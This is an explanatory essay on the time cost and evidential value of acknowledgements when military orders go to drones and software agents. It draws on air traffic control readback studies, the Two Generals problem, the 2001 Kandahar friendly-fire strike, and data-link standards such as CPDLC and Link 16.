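# The time cost of acknowledgement when military orders go to AI agents

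## What an acknowledgement proves and how to count its cost

An acknowledgement is a reply from which the sender of an order learns something about what happened to it. Soldiers and pilots speak acknowledgements over the radio, and computers send them automatically, often many times a second. People want these replies because interference can block a message, a listener can mishear a number, or a vehicle can lack the fuel for the job. But waiting for a reply takes time, and the reply takes up room on a channel that other messages may need.

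Armed forces now give some of their orders to software. Tasking means giving a specific job to a person, a vehicle or a software agent, such as the program that flies a drone or a language-model agent (a large language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools and sending messages). Ten seconds spent repeating an order back hardly matter when a staff plans for an hour, but if a program produces the plan in two seconds, repeating the order back takes five times as long as the planning. Military planners care about this delay because it reduces tempo, the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. Whether a force should give up a reply to gain tempo depends on which errors that reply catches, which varies widely between replies.

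### One order and four replies

Suppose an operator orders a drone to search the north bank of a river between two bridges, and to finish by 14:20.

The quickest reply comes from the drone's radio, which checks that the message arrived undamaged and answers automatically. This machine receipt, a standard feature of military data links, shows only that the order reached the receiving equipment. The radio can send it even if the mission software, the program that plans and flies the drone's tasks, has crashed. The receipt may even come from the wrong drone. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) describes how a message with a corrupted address can reach an unintended machine, which then acknowledges it. The nearest spoken equivalent is ROGER, which confirms that a pilot has received a message but not that the pilot has understood it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's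 *SERA.14045 Transmitting technique* defines it as "I have received all of your last transmission."

A readback gives evidence of understanding. The drone returns the content of the order (north bank, between the bridges, done by 14:20), and the operator compares it with what he meant. This comparison is called the hearback, and without it a readback catches no errors. A program has "understood" an order, in a narrow sense, when the task stored in the mission software has the same content as the order. The readback is evidence of this only if the software composes it from the stored task. A radio that echoed the incoming text would return a perfect readback even if the mission software had misread the order. If the operator meant the south bank but typed "north", the drone will return "north", and he will have to notice the mistake himself.

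The next step is acceptance, when the mission software checks the fuel, the airspace limits and the other jobs in its queue, then commits to the search or refuses it. On the radio, these answers are WILCO ("will comply") and UNABLE. The CAA defines WILCO as meaning that the speaker understands the message and will comply with it. But the word doesn't repeat the order, so a pilot who misheard an altitude can say WILCO in good faith. Even after an order is accepted, a headwind or an engine fault can prevent the aircraft from carrying it out.

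In the last reply, the completion report, the drone states that the search is done. This shows that its software has reached the state labelled "complete". If the navigation has drifted, the drone may have searched the wrong stretch of river and will still report completion.

The same ambiguity exists in computer networks. Saltzer and Kaashoek list five things an acknowledgement can mean in a protocol. Three are housekeeping (the sender may stop its timer, discard its copy of the message, or send the next one). The other two are that the receiver has accepted the message for consideration and that it has completed the work. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise readers to establish which meaning applies whenever the word comes up.

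Human confirmation is a person's approval, which must come before a proposed or ordered action may proceed. None of these replies grants that approval. A planning program could order the river search and the drone could return all four replies without anyone approving the search. An officer can also approve a strike and have the approval get lost on its way to the aircraft, because an approval travels as a message too. Even a human pilot who answers WILCO is only accepting an order that someone else had the authority to give. A force that wants to save time must therefore decide separately whether to stop requiring human confirmation and whether to stop requiring replies, since each choice has its own savings and risks.

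### The delay of a blocking loop

A blocking acknowledgement is one that must arrive before the action may start. Its delay has four parts:

delay = transmission time + (number of round trips × round-trip time) + processing time + human time

Transmission time is how long the equipment takes to put the messages' bits onto the link, so it depends on message length and data rate. Round-trip time is how long a message and its reply take to travel out and back. Processing time is how long the receiver's software takes to read the order and compose an answer. Human time is how long any people involved take to read, think, speak or press a button.

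Distance sets a minimum round-trip time. Saltzer and Kaashoek give about 20 milliseconds for a signal to cross the 2,600 miles from Boston to Los Angeles by the most direct route, and 244 milliseconds by way of a geostationary satellite. A round trip by satellite therefore takes nearly half a second, and better computers can't shorten it. Queues add to this delay. In the simplest theoretical model, the average time a message spends at a relay, including its own transmission, is 1/(1 − ρ) times the time needed to send one message, where ρ is the fraction of the link's capacity in use. The factor is 2 at 50% use and 20 at 95%. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that real networks depart from this model, partly because they discard messages when their buffers fill, but delay does climb steeply as a link approaches its capacity.

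Suppose the drone waits for a full readback loop over such a satellite. The order goes out, the readback comes back, and the go-ahead goes out, which makes one and a half round trips, or 0.73 seconds of travel. Three messages of 1,000 bits each at 10,000 bits per second add 0.3 seconds, and the drone's software adds 0.05. If the operator needs 4 seconds to read and compare, the loop takes about 5.1 seconds, and the operator accounts for nearly four fifths of it. Replacing the satellite with the direct Boston to Los Angeles route would save only about 0.7 seconds. If a program makes the comparison in negligible time instead, the loop falls to about 1.1 seconds, most of it spent on the link. A language-model agent that took 2 seconds to compose its readback would add back about half of the time saved by replacing the operator.

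These figures assume that every message arrives. If one is lost, the sender can tell only from the missing acknowledgement, and must decide how long to wait before trying again. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe protocols that set the timer at around 150% of the recent round-trip time and double it after each failure. On the satellite link, the waits would be 0.73, 1.5 and 2.9 seconds. If each attempt has a 20% chance of failing, three attempts in a row will fail 0.8% of the time, after about 5 seconds of waiting. That is rare enough for many uses, but the calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they aren't when a jammer causes them.

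### Replies that travel while the work goes on

An agent sends a non-blocking acknowledgement while it is carrying out the order. The drone turns towards the river as soon as it receives the order and sends its readback on the way.

The saving is easiest to see with many orders. Under what Saltzer and Kaashoek call a lock-step protocol, the sender waits for each message to be acknowledged before transmitting the next, so N messages take N round trips. If the sender instead transmits them all without pausing for acknowledgements, the batch takes N transmission times plus a single round trip. For twenty orders over the satellite link, that cuts travel time from 9.8 seconds to about 0.5. In exchange, the sender has to keep a list of unacknowledged orders and a timer for following up on them.

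A non-blocking reply still uses as much bandwidth as a blocking one, because it is just as long. If orders fill 45% of a shared radio channel and each draws a reply of equal length, the channel becomes 90% full. By the queuing formula, the average time at the transmitter rises from 1.8 message-times to 10. Every order waits longer, including those that nobody needed to acknowledge. On a lightly used channel the effect is negligible.

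A non-blocking readback also catches errors later than a blocking one, so it is as useful only when the sender can finish checking it before the action becomes irreversible. If the drone needs ten minutes to reach the river, the operator has time to notice "north" and turn the drone round, though this wastes some fuel. If the order was to release a weapon, the correction may arrive after the release.

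### When waiting pays

For a reply that does block, a simple inequality sets the benefit against the cost. Waiting pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > delay × value of a second

Both sides of the comparison are averages per order. Suppose a headquarters sends 1,000 orders, of which 1% are wrong, and a readback catches 80% of the wrong ones but delays every order by 5 seconds. The readbacks prevent 8 errors and add 5,000 seconds of delay, or 625 seconds per error prevented. Waiting is worthwhile if one error does more harm than 625 seconds of delay. Firing on friendly troops is clearly worse than that delay, while sending a drone to the wrong bank of a river may or may not be.

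The break-even point moves in proportion to its inputs. If only one order in a thousand is wrong, preventing each error takes 6,250 seconds. At the original error rate, if a program does the hearback and shortens the loop to 1.1 seconds, the time per prevented error falls to about 135 seconds, provided the program still catches 80% of the errors. If it catches only 20%, the time rises to about 540 seconds, and most of the gain from automation is lost. Researchers have measured error rates for spoken readbacks in air traffic control, but those rates may not hold for software, which does not mishear numbers but fails in other ways.

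The rule's worst weakness is probably its assumption that every second has the same value. If a missile will arrive in four seconds, a five-second check loses the whole engagement, while the same check an hour earlier does almost no harm. Averaging the two gives a figure that fits neither case. The loss per error is also hard to quantify when the loss is a life, and a few catastrophic errors can outweigh hundreds of trivial ones. The share of errors caught depends on the kind of reply and the kind of error. A machine receipt may catch nearly every lost order but no misunderstood ones, so a single figure for "acknowledgement" would mislead.

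### Why no number of replies gives certainty

No number of replies can remove all doubt about whether a message arrived. The drone can acknowledge an order to assure the operator that it arrived, but then the drone can't be sure that its acknowledgement arrived unless the operator acknowledges that, and so on without end. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s. The standard illustration is the Two Generals problem, or coordinated attack problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* credits to Gray (1978).

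*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured by the enemy. On this night, he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to agree on an attack?

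They never manage it. General A proposes dawn, but will not move until he knows that B has the message. B sends an acknowledgement, and now B will not move until he knows that A has that. The proof that no cleverer exchange exists goes by induction on the number of messages delivered:

1. With no messages delivered, B knows of no plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Assume that k messages are not enough, and suppose that k + 1 were.
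3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. Since the generals only ever attack together, the other one must attack even when that message fails to arrive.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of knowledge. In their sense, a party, whether a general or a processor, knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with what that party has observed. Eφ means "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. They prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, whereas each delivered message adds at most one level. More generally, they prove that where messages may always fail, communication cannot make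 anything common knowledge that would not have become so without it. Even if delivery is guaranteed, the generals cannot guarantee a joint attack when there is no upper limit on how long delivery may take.

Very little of this applies to the drone searching the river. The operator wants to know that the drone has the order, and one acknowledgement confirms it. The drone can search without knowing whether its reply got through. The problem matters when each party's action is dangerous unless the other acts too, as when one drone must jam a radar while another flies past it. Even then, the theorem depends on strict assumptions. It assumes the generals start without a plan, so it doesn't apply to two commanders who agree before they part to attack at dawn whatever happens. Halpern and Moses also note that with a clock everyone can read, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is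 five o'clock.

The theorem rules out certainty but not high probability. Halpern and Moses say that, given suitable assumptions about delivery, a protocol can make it very probable that the second general joins the first, though they leave the details to the reader. One such protocol needs no acknowledgement. General A sends ten messengers and attacks at dawn regardless, and B attacks if any messenger arrives. If the enemy has an independent 20% chance of catching each messenger, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. This uses more bandwidth but requires no round trips, which suits a force short of time. As with the retries above, an enemy who closes the only road stops all ten messengers.

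An operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the order or the reply was lost. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that further protocol steps can reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it completely. If the operator sends the order again, the drone may receive it twice. This is harmless if the order is "search the north bank", but it can do a good deal of harm if the order is "move 500 metres north", because the drone may move twice as far as intended. The usual remedy is to number the orders, so that the drone can discard a repeat and resend its acknowledgement.

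### Which end the reply comes from

The Two Generals problem concerns links that lose messages, but even with a perfect link, the operator would not know most of what he wants to know. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why. It argues that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of a connection, and that a network can supply only an incomplete version by itself.

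Delivery receipts are perhaps the oldest example. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a short packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message. The packet helped the network control congestion, but according to Saltzer and colleagues it was never much use to the programs sending the messages. The sending program needed to find out whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and many things could go wrong between delivery and action. Only the receiving application could report whether it had acted.

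They consider a way round this. The receiving computer could take responsibility, when it accepts delivery, for making sure that the application acts. A single early receipt would then be enough. This works for some applications, but not if the application can refuse the request or should act only when other machines succeed in their parts. Military tasking often has both features. A drone may be unable to comply, and a strike may depend on successful jamming by another machine.

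Data can be corrupted even when the checks on every link of a network pass, as happened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A network there checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes roughly once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no check applied. The fault corrupted several source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. An order relayed through three radios could be corrupted in the same way even if each radio returned a clean receipt. A readback from the drone's mission software would reveal the error because it covers the whole path.

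Saltzer and colleagues still see low-level receipts as a way to improve performance. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so a sender who checks only at the end will usually have to start again. Catching each loss as it happens requires much less resending. If the drone's machine receipt doesn't arrive, the operator knows within a second or so to resend the order. Without machine receipts, he might not learn of the loss until 14:20, when no completion report arrives.

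The argument does not always favour more checking, either. In a live conversation over a packet network, delaying the sound to repair a damaged fragment does more harm than the damage itself, and the listener can ask the speaker to repeat himself. Repair makes more sense for a recorded message, because a short delay hurts nobody and the listener cannot ask the speaker to repeat anything.

For some orders, the result serves as the acknowledgement. Saltzer and colleagues describe a storage system called SWALLOW whose network layer sent no delivery receipts. When a program asked to read data, the arrival of the data was acknowledgement enough, and leaving out separate receipts halved the number of messages. A request to write data produced no such reply, so the storage software had to report that the data was safe. The river search resembles a read, since the pictures of the north bank show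 that the drone received, understood and carried out the order. An order to jam a radar resembles a write, so the operator will need a report.

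## Spoken readback in air traffic control and close air support

Air traffic control is probably the best-measured acknowledgement loop. Controllers give pilots orders by voice, pilots repeat most of them, and the control centres record everything. Since the early 1990s, researchers working for the US Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have counted the readback mistakes in samples of these recordings and how many of them controllers let pass.

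### From clearance to correction

The loop starts when a controller issues a clearance or instruction, such as a change to radio frequency 125.46. The pilot reads back "twenty-five forty-six" and adds the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens for errors, a step called the hearback, and if satisfied usually just moves on to the next aircraft. Otherwise, the controller repeats the item and the pilot reads it back again.

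Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, gives an example of the readback loop working. A controller told an airliner to fly a heading of 180, join a particular route and descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot read back a heading of 120 and asked whether the altitude was 16,000 or 12,000. The controller repeated the heading and the altitude, and the pilot then got them right. In another exchange on the same tapes, a pilot gave the wrong air pressure setting for his altimeter and a speed of 300 knots instead of 200 in a single readback. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which he had heard last, but missed the speed.

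Without a readback, the controller has nothing to compare with the original instruction. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) describes a crew who asked to fly directly to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but the captain heard "when able". The first officer acknowledged with only the flight number, so the controller could not tell that the captain had mistaken a refusal for permission.

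A correct readback doesn't guarantee correct action, either. One pilot read a new frequency back correctly, then dialled the wrong one and had to call back to ask for it again.

### What a readback costs in time

The most useful source on timing is *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017). It covers ten one-hour recordings from June 2016, containing 3,816 transmissions. With the silences removed, the recordings hold about 211 minutes of speech, or 3.3 seconds per transmission. NASA has put the pause before a readback begins at about 0.6 seconds. If a readback is as long as an average transmission, it takes about 4 seconds including the pause, and a correction followed by a second readback adds about 8 more. At an ordinary speaking rate, 3.3 seconds is enough for eight or nine words, which covers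 a frequency and a call sign but not a long clearance.

Lennertz and colleagues measured longer waits. Pilots began replying to a frequency change an average of 8 seconds after the controller began the order, although the order itself lasts only three or four seconds. Much of the difference probably comes from pilots who did not answer promptly. In 46 cases, 8% of all frequency changes, the controller had to call again. The slowest reply took 8 minutes and 20 seconds, which by itself adds nearly a second to the average. In seven cases the pilot had still not replied when the recording ended. The controller could tell from these silences that the order might not have got through, so a readback also confirms delivery, as a machine receipt does.

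Most of these readbacks don't delay the action, since a pilot can start a turn while reading back the heading, but they occupy the frequency. Roughly a quarter of the Kansas City transmissions were pilots acknowledging orders. If they were of average length, these replies took up about 55 minutes of the ten hours, or 9%.

Whether that matters depends on the traffic. The frequency was in use 35% of the time on average, but 64% in the busiest hour. If acknowledgements made up a quarter of the speech in that hour too, removing them would have cut use to about 47%. The average time to get a message through would then fall from 2.8 times the length of an average message to 1.9 times, according to the simple queuing formula for a shared link. This is only a rough guide, because pilots don't queue as neatly as data packets and almost 2% of transmissions collided with another. Frequencies were busiest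 in bad weather and turbulence, when pilots most need to ask for a different route or altitude. Lennertz and colleagues expect text messages between controllers and pilots to relieve some of this load.

Approach control, which handles aircraft climbing away from airports and descending towards them, can be even busier. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, studied 50 hours of heavy traffic recorded at five of the busiest US facilities between October 2003 and February 2004. They report about 13 messages and 76 seconds of airtime per aircraft, or nearly 6 seconds per message. The 76 seconds probably include pauses, because a new aircraft called every 66 to 86 seconds and that much speech for each would have left almost no silence on the frequency.

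Controllers under pressure sometimes save time by talking faster, but this leads to more mistakes. Cardosi and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which the same controller read complex clearances at two speeds. The share that led to a readback error or a request to repeat rose from 5% at 156 words a minute to 12% at 210. Over a hundred transmissions of average length, the faster speech would save about 85 seconds. Seven extra repeats at 8 seconds each would use up 56 of those seconds, not counting any mistakes that nobody noticed.

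### How often pilots and controllers make mistakes

In the 1990s, Cardosi led a series of studies of taped controller-pilot communications. The en route study covered aircraft cruising between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered the controllers who manage runways, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control. Each study used 47 or 48 hours of tape from eight or ten facilities, about half from periods of high workload and half from periods of moderate workload. Former controllers and pilots listened to the tapes and noted every readback that differed from the order. If the controller did not correct the difference, they also counted a hearback error.

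| Setting and year of report | Hours of tape | Orders | Readback errors | Errors per hour | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 0.6 | 3 (11%) |
| Tower, 1994 | 48 | 8,444 | 19 (0.23%) | 0.4 | 7 (37%) |
| Approach control, 1996 | 48 | 9,409 | 81 (0.86%) | 1.7 | 32 (40%) |
| Kansas City, en route, 2017 | 10 | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 0.9 | 2 (22%) |

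In each of these studies, fewer than one order in a hundred produced a readback error, but controllers issue so many orders that this still comes to about one error per hour on each frequency. In the three 1990s studies combined, controllers missed a third of the errors. The en route error rate was almost the same in 1993 and 2017. The Kansas City miss rate is much less certain because it comes from two misses in only nine errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 60%.

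En route, only 4% of clearances had five or more pieces of information, but these accounted for 26% of the errors. On the approach-control tapes, controllers missed 21% of altitude errors and 24% of frequency errors, but 55% of heading errors. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that altitudes and frequencies are easier to check because a controller assigns the same ones over and over. If so, a controller giving unusual orders may miss a larger share of errors than these averages.

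The error rates are low partly because the researchers counted only mistakes in readbacks. A pilot who misunderstood an order and answered "roger" was not counted as making an error. At the towers, pilots gave a full readback to only 28% of orders and a partial one to another 37%. Most of the rest got a bare acknowledgement, sometimes just a click of the microphone. The tower error rate of 0.23% is therefore a poor guide to how often tower pilots misunderstood. In approach control, full readbacks rose from 60% of replies in the 1996 study to more than 82% in the study by Prinzo and colleagues.

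If each readback takes 4 seconds, these counts imply that pilots used roughly 8 minutes of airtime for every error corrected in en route control, 11 minutes in approach control and 30 minutes at the towers. These figures can go into the break-even rule, although readbacks here mostly tie up the shared frequency rather than delay the aircraft giving them.

### Why one study found so many more errors

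A later study of approach control reported very different numbers. It found a readback error rate of 6%, and controllers failed to correct 92% of the errors, according to *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017). The study's researchers suggested that a different method of analysis might explain the gap, so the 92% figure may not mean that hearback hardly works.

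The measured error rate can depend heavily on what counts as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, counted a readback as faulty if it left out part of the order. By that standard, about 71% of pilots' replies were faulty. Most of these only omitted something, and 4% contained a substitution or transposition, sometimes along with an omission. Even this 4% is about five times the rate in Cardosi's en route study. Some of the errors involved slang, such as "nineteen zip" for "one one niner point zero", which an American controller would probably have understood.

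Controllers use a looser standard. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at John F. Kennedy airport in New York. Controllers accepted readbacks in which pilots changed the order of the items, left out the direction of a turn or said goodbye instead of repeating the new frequency. They demanded a correction in only three exchanges, each time because the pilot had got a runway, taxiway or frequency wrong.

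A strict count therefore raises both the error rate and the miss rate, because it adds many small deviations that controllers see no reason to correct. For example, if 1,000 readbacks contain 8 serious errors and the controller corrects 5, the error rate is 0.8% and the miss rate is 38%, much as in the 1996 study. If a stricter analyst also counts 52 harmless deviations that the controller ignored, the same readbacks contain 60 errors, 55 of them uncorrected. This raises the error rate to 6% and the miss rate to 92%.

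This shows that the two sets of results could describe very similar radio traffic, though it doesn't prove that the later study counted this way. Heavier traffic alone could not explain the gap, because even if every error on the 1996 tapes had come from the busier half, the rate in that half would have been below 2%. The lower figures seem more useful for judging whether readback prevents harm, because they leave out most of the differences that controllers can safely ignore. They may still understate the danger if controllers ignore too much.

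### Checking readbacks by machine

If controllers miss a third of readback errors, software that monitors both sides of the conversation might catch some of the errors they miss. Chen and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation tested this idea on recordings from Kennedy airport. In their design, speech recognition turns the controller's order and the pilot's reply into text, and a second program matches the two by call sign. A third extracts the meaning of each, such as "hold short" (stop before entering) plus a runway number. The system then compares the two meanings and alerts the controller to a mismatch or a missing readback.

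Pilots were harder to transcribe than controllers. After training on 127 hours of air traffic recordings, the best version got 15% of controllers' words wrong and 32% of pilots'. It did better on important phrases, recognising a pilot's "hold short" instruction completely 88% of the time. It got the aircraft's call sign right in only 63% of pilot transmissions, although the timing of a reply usually shows which order it answers.

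The team then simulated alerts for orders to hold short of a runway. Pilots had read 199 of these orders back completely, and the system would have raised a false alarm on 18 of them, or 9%. Real errors are much rarer than that. If 1,000 readbacks contain 8 errors, a 9% false alarm rate produces about 90 false alarms. Even if the system detected all 8 errors, only about one alert in twelve would be genuine, and the controller would already have noticed most of those errors. This is only an indication, because the simulated rule looked for missing items and ignored wrong numbers, but a controller would soon learn to distrust such a system.

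The accuracy figures are out of date. The team chose a simple recogniser for a first trial, although more advanced neural-network ones already existed, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2017. Even with better transcription, a program would still have to decide which differences between an instruction and its readback deserve an alert. For example, one pilot, told to follow another aircraft and cross a runway, replied that he would follow it to a different runway further on. The controller took this as acceptance of the crossing, but a program would need a map of the airport to reach the same conclusion.

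It is also unclear how much harm readback can prevent. Chen and colleagues estimate that one readback error in 407,000 leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without permission. Their calculation assumes one error per hour on every tower frequency, day and night. That is more than twice the rate on Cardosi's tower tapes, so the true risk per error is probably higher, but still very small. Most uncorrected errors do no damage, because controllers keep watching the aircraft after the readback and can step in.

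### Readback before an air strike

In close air support, aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, and there is much less opportunity to intervene later. A controller on the ground, called a joint terminal attack controller in the US military, gives the pilot a standard nine-line briefing. It covers the approach to the target, the target's elevation, description and location, how the controller will mark it, where friendly troops are, and how the aircraft should leave.

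US joint doctrine, in Joint Publication 3-09.3, requires the crew to read back only the target's elevation (line 4), its location (line 6) and any restrictions, such as the direction from which the aircraft must attack. Reading back an elevation, a ten-digit grid reference and an attack heading takes perhaps 20 to 25 words, or 8 to 10 seconds.

The choice makes sense because these items largely determine where the bomb lands, and a mistake in one of them can easily sound plausible. One wrong digit in a ten-digit grid reference can move the aim point by anywhere from a metre to 90 kilometres, depending on its place. An error of a few hundred metres is perhaps the most dangerous, since the wrong point may lie among friendly troops. Elevation matters because a bomb travels forwards as it falls. If the ground is 100 metres lower than the crew believe and the bomb descends at 45 degrees, it lands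 about 100 metres beyond the target. A restriction on the direction of attack can keep a bomb that falls long or short away from friendly positions. A wrong description of the target is easier to notice if the pilot can see the target.

For attacks that rely on coordinates, doctrine calls for the crew to read the numbers from the aircraft's own systems rather than from their notes, so that the readback checks what they entered as well as what they heard. This would expose a mistake like that of the pilot who repeated a frequency correctly and then dialled another. The readback is also blocking, because the controller should not clear the attack until he has heard the correct numbers.

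### The strike of 5 December 2001

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 bomber supporting US special forces north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on their position. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies, and wounded many others.

The best-known explanation comes from a senior defence official who spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post* in March 2002. The official said an Air Force controller was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. He had already done this for a Navy fighter, and did it again in the different format that the B-52 needed. Then the battery died. When he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own location, as designed. The controller didn't realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber. The account fits what happened, but because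 it rests on one unnamed official, the battery change should be treated as the reported cause rather than an established one.

If the account is right, a readback could not have prevented the strike. The crew could have read back every digit correctly from the bomber's own systems, and the controller would have found that they matched the number on his screen.

Air traffic controllers make a related mistake when they give an order they didn't intend. Cardosi and colleagues call it a "Hearback Type II" error when the pilot reads the wrong order back correctly and the controller fails to notice. It accounted for 18% of the errors in the 386 incident reports they analysed. The share in everyday traffic may be different, because people mostly report errors that had consequences. In one case a controller assigned a heading of 200 when he meant 050, and the pilot repeated 200. He could have noticed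 the mistake because he knew which heading he wanted, whereas the controller in Afghanistan had no way to notice his, since he believed that the coordinates on his screen were the target's.

Catching that error would have required information from a source other than the receiver. The briefing includes the position of friendly troops, but it might not have revealed the error, because the controller gives that position as a direction and distance from the target. If the target coordinates are wrong, the troops' position on the crew's map is off by the same amount, and the briefing still looks consistent. A separate report of the troops' location would have shown that they were at the target coordinates.

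## Tactical data links that separate machine receipt from human acceptance

When a pilot reads back a heading, the controller learns from one reply that the order arrived, that the pilot heard it correctly and, usually, that the pilot intends to fly it. Data links split this reply in two. The receiving equipment automatically reports that the message has arrived, and a person later accepts or refuses the order. The sender can therefore tell a lost message from a slow answer, but the person's answer no longer repeats the order.

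### Text messages between controllers and pilots

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) let a controller send a pilot a short text, such as an instruction to climb to flight level 350 (about 35,000 feet), instead of speaking. In the European service, the aircraft's equipment answers each operational message with a logical acknowledgement (LACK), whether or not the crew have read it. The crew then answer WILCO, UNABLE or STANDBY. EUROCONTROL's *ATC Data Link Operational Guidance in support of DLS Regulation No 29/2009* (2012) lets each control centre choose whether its controllers see every LACK or only a warning when one fails to arrive.

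In the FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, a set of rules for US controllers, WILCO, UNABLE and ROGER have the same meanings as on the radio, and STANDBY means an answer will follow shortly. ROGER is the only correct answer to free text, which the controller types instead of choosing a standard message. The rules forbid controllers from using free text for instructions that need an acknowledgement. Otherwise a crew could confirm receiving an order to climb without agreeing to it.

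EUROCONTROL requires no spoken readback of these messages unless the local authority asks for one. A pilot can't mishear a number on a screen and can look at it again, but he can still misread it or enter the wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the controller would receive the same WILCO. As a partial substitute, US controllers can send a message asking the crew to confirm their assigned altitude, and the crew read back the number in their reply. If the reply doesn't come in time, the FAA tells the controller to verify the altitude by voice.

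A single reply also covers everything in a message. Suppose a controller sends one message telling a crew to climb to flight level 310 and hold Mach 0.80, and the crew can climb but can't hold that speed. Under the European procedure, they must answer UNABLE to the whole message. The controller then knows that the crew can't do everything in the message, but may not know which part is the problem.

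### How long the sender waits

The FAA's *Data Link Communications* (2017) describes a performance standard called RCP 240, which applies, for example, where aircraft fly on closely spaced tracks over the North Atlantic. RCP stands for "required communication performance", and 240 is the number of seconds after which the controller must give up on the exchange and use another procedure. The time divides as follows:

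| Part of the exchange | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Controller | 30 seconds |
| Ground system, network and aircraft equipment, out and back | 150 seconds |
| Crew | 60 seconds |

The equipment must finish its part within 150 seconds in 99.9% of exchanges, and within 120 seconds in 95%. A slower standard, RCP 400, gives the equipment 310 seconds and leaves the human allowances unchanged. These are upper limits, so the average exchange may be much quicker, but an airliner at 480 knots covers 32 nautical miles in 240 seconds. If software replaced both the controller and the crew and answered instantly, the limit under the first standard would still be 150 seconds.

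The European limits are shorter. If no LACK arrives within 40 seconds, the ground system notifies the controller. If the crew haven't answered within 120 seconds, the system closes the exchange and the controller calls them by voice. A STANDBY reply from the crew restarts the 120-second limit.

The aircraft's own timer gives the crew 100 seconds to respond after the message arrives. It normally runs out before the controller's timer, so the crew can't accept an order that has already timed out on the ground. But a slow network can reverse this sequence. If a message takes 30 seconds to arrive and its LACK takes 5 seconds to return, both are within their limits. The crew can then answer until 130 seconds after the controller sent the message, 10 seconds after the ground system closed the exchange. By that time the controller may be giving them a different order by voice. An aircraft that receives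 a message more than 40 seconds old either rejects it automatically or displays it with a warning, which prevents worse cases.

The controller can't recall a message after sending it. To correct one, he has to tell the crew by voice to disregard it, and they may not have seen it yet. He also can't send a second altitude instruction by data link while the first is still open. If the whole service fails, EUROCONTROL tells both sides to treat every unanswered message as undelivered and start again by voice.

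These delays make CPDLC a poor way to prevent a collision. EUROCONTROL keeps voice as the primary means of communication and limits CPDLC to routine exchanges in upper airspace, when the controller does not need to act promptly. The FAA likewise tells controllers not to use CPDLC for immediate clearances unless voice is unworkable.

### Receipt and compliance on military networks

Link 16 is a tactical data network on which US and NATO aircraft, ships and ground units exchange orders, radar tracks and their own positions. For some messages, including orders that assign an aircraft to a mission, it uses a procedure called receipt/compliance. The receiving computer returns a machine receipt, or reports that it cannot process the message. The operator then answers WILCO ("will comply") or CANTCO ("cannot comply"), and may send HAVCO ("have complied") when the job is done.

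If no machine receipt comes back, the sending system normally repeats the order and eventually alerts its own operator. If a receipt arrives but no human answer does, repeating the order makes less sense, because it has already arrived and the sender needs to find out why nobody has responded. With a single combined reply, the sender could not tell these two cases apart.

MIL-STD-2045-47001, a US military standard, defines a header intended for digital messages sent over channels with limited bandwidth (Department of Defense, 2005). The header lets the sender separately request an acknowledgement from the machine, an acknowledgement from the operator, and a reply from the operator. The answer contains one of six codes.

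| Code | Normal source | Meaning | What the sender still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine receipt | Equipment | The message arrived | Whether anyone has read it |
| CANTPRO | Equipment | The system cannot process the message | Whether the operator could have complied |
| Operator acknowledge | Person | The operator has seen the message | Whether the operator will comply |
| WILCO | Person | The operator accepts the order | Whether the operator read it correctly or will succeed |
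| CANTCO | Person | The operator cannot comply | Whether the problem is temporary |
| HAVCO | Person | The operator reports completion | Whether the operator did the right job |

The operator can add a reason to a CANTCO, such as a shortage of fuel or ammunition, which helps the sender decide whether to wait or give the job to someone else. The answer also includes the date and time of the original message, so the sender can match the two.

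The separate operator acknowledgement is useful when a decision takes time. A battery commander who needs ten minutes to check his ammunition can show at once that he has seen the order. With only a machine receipt, the sender can't tell whether the commander is checking or hasn't seen the order.

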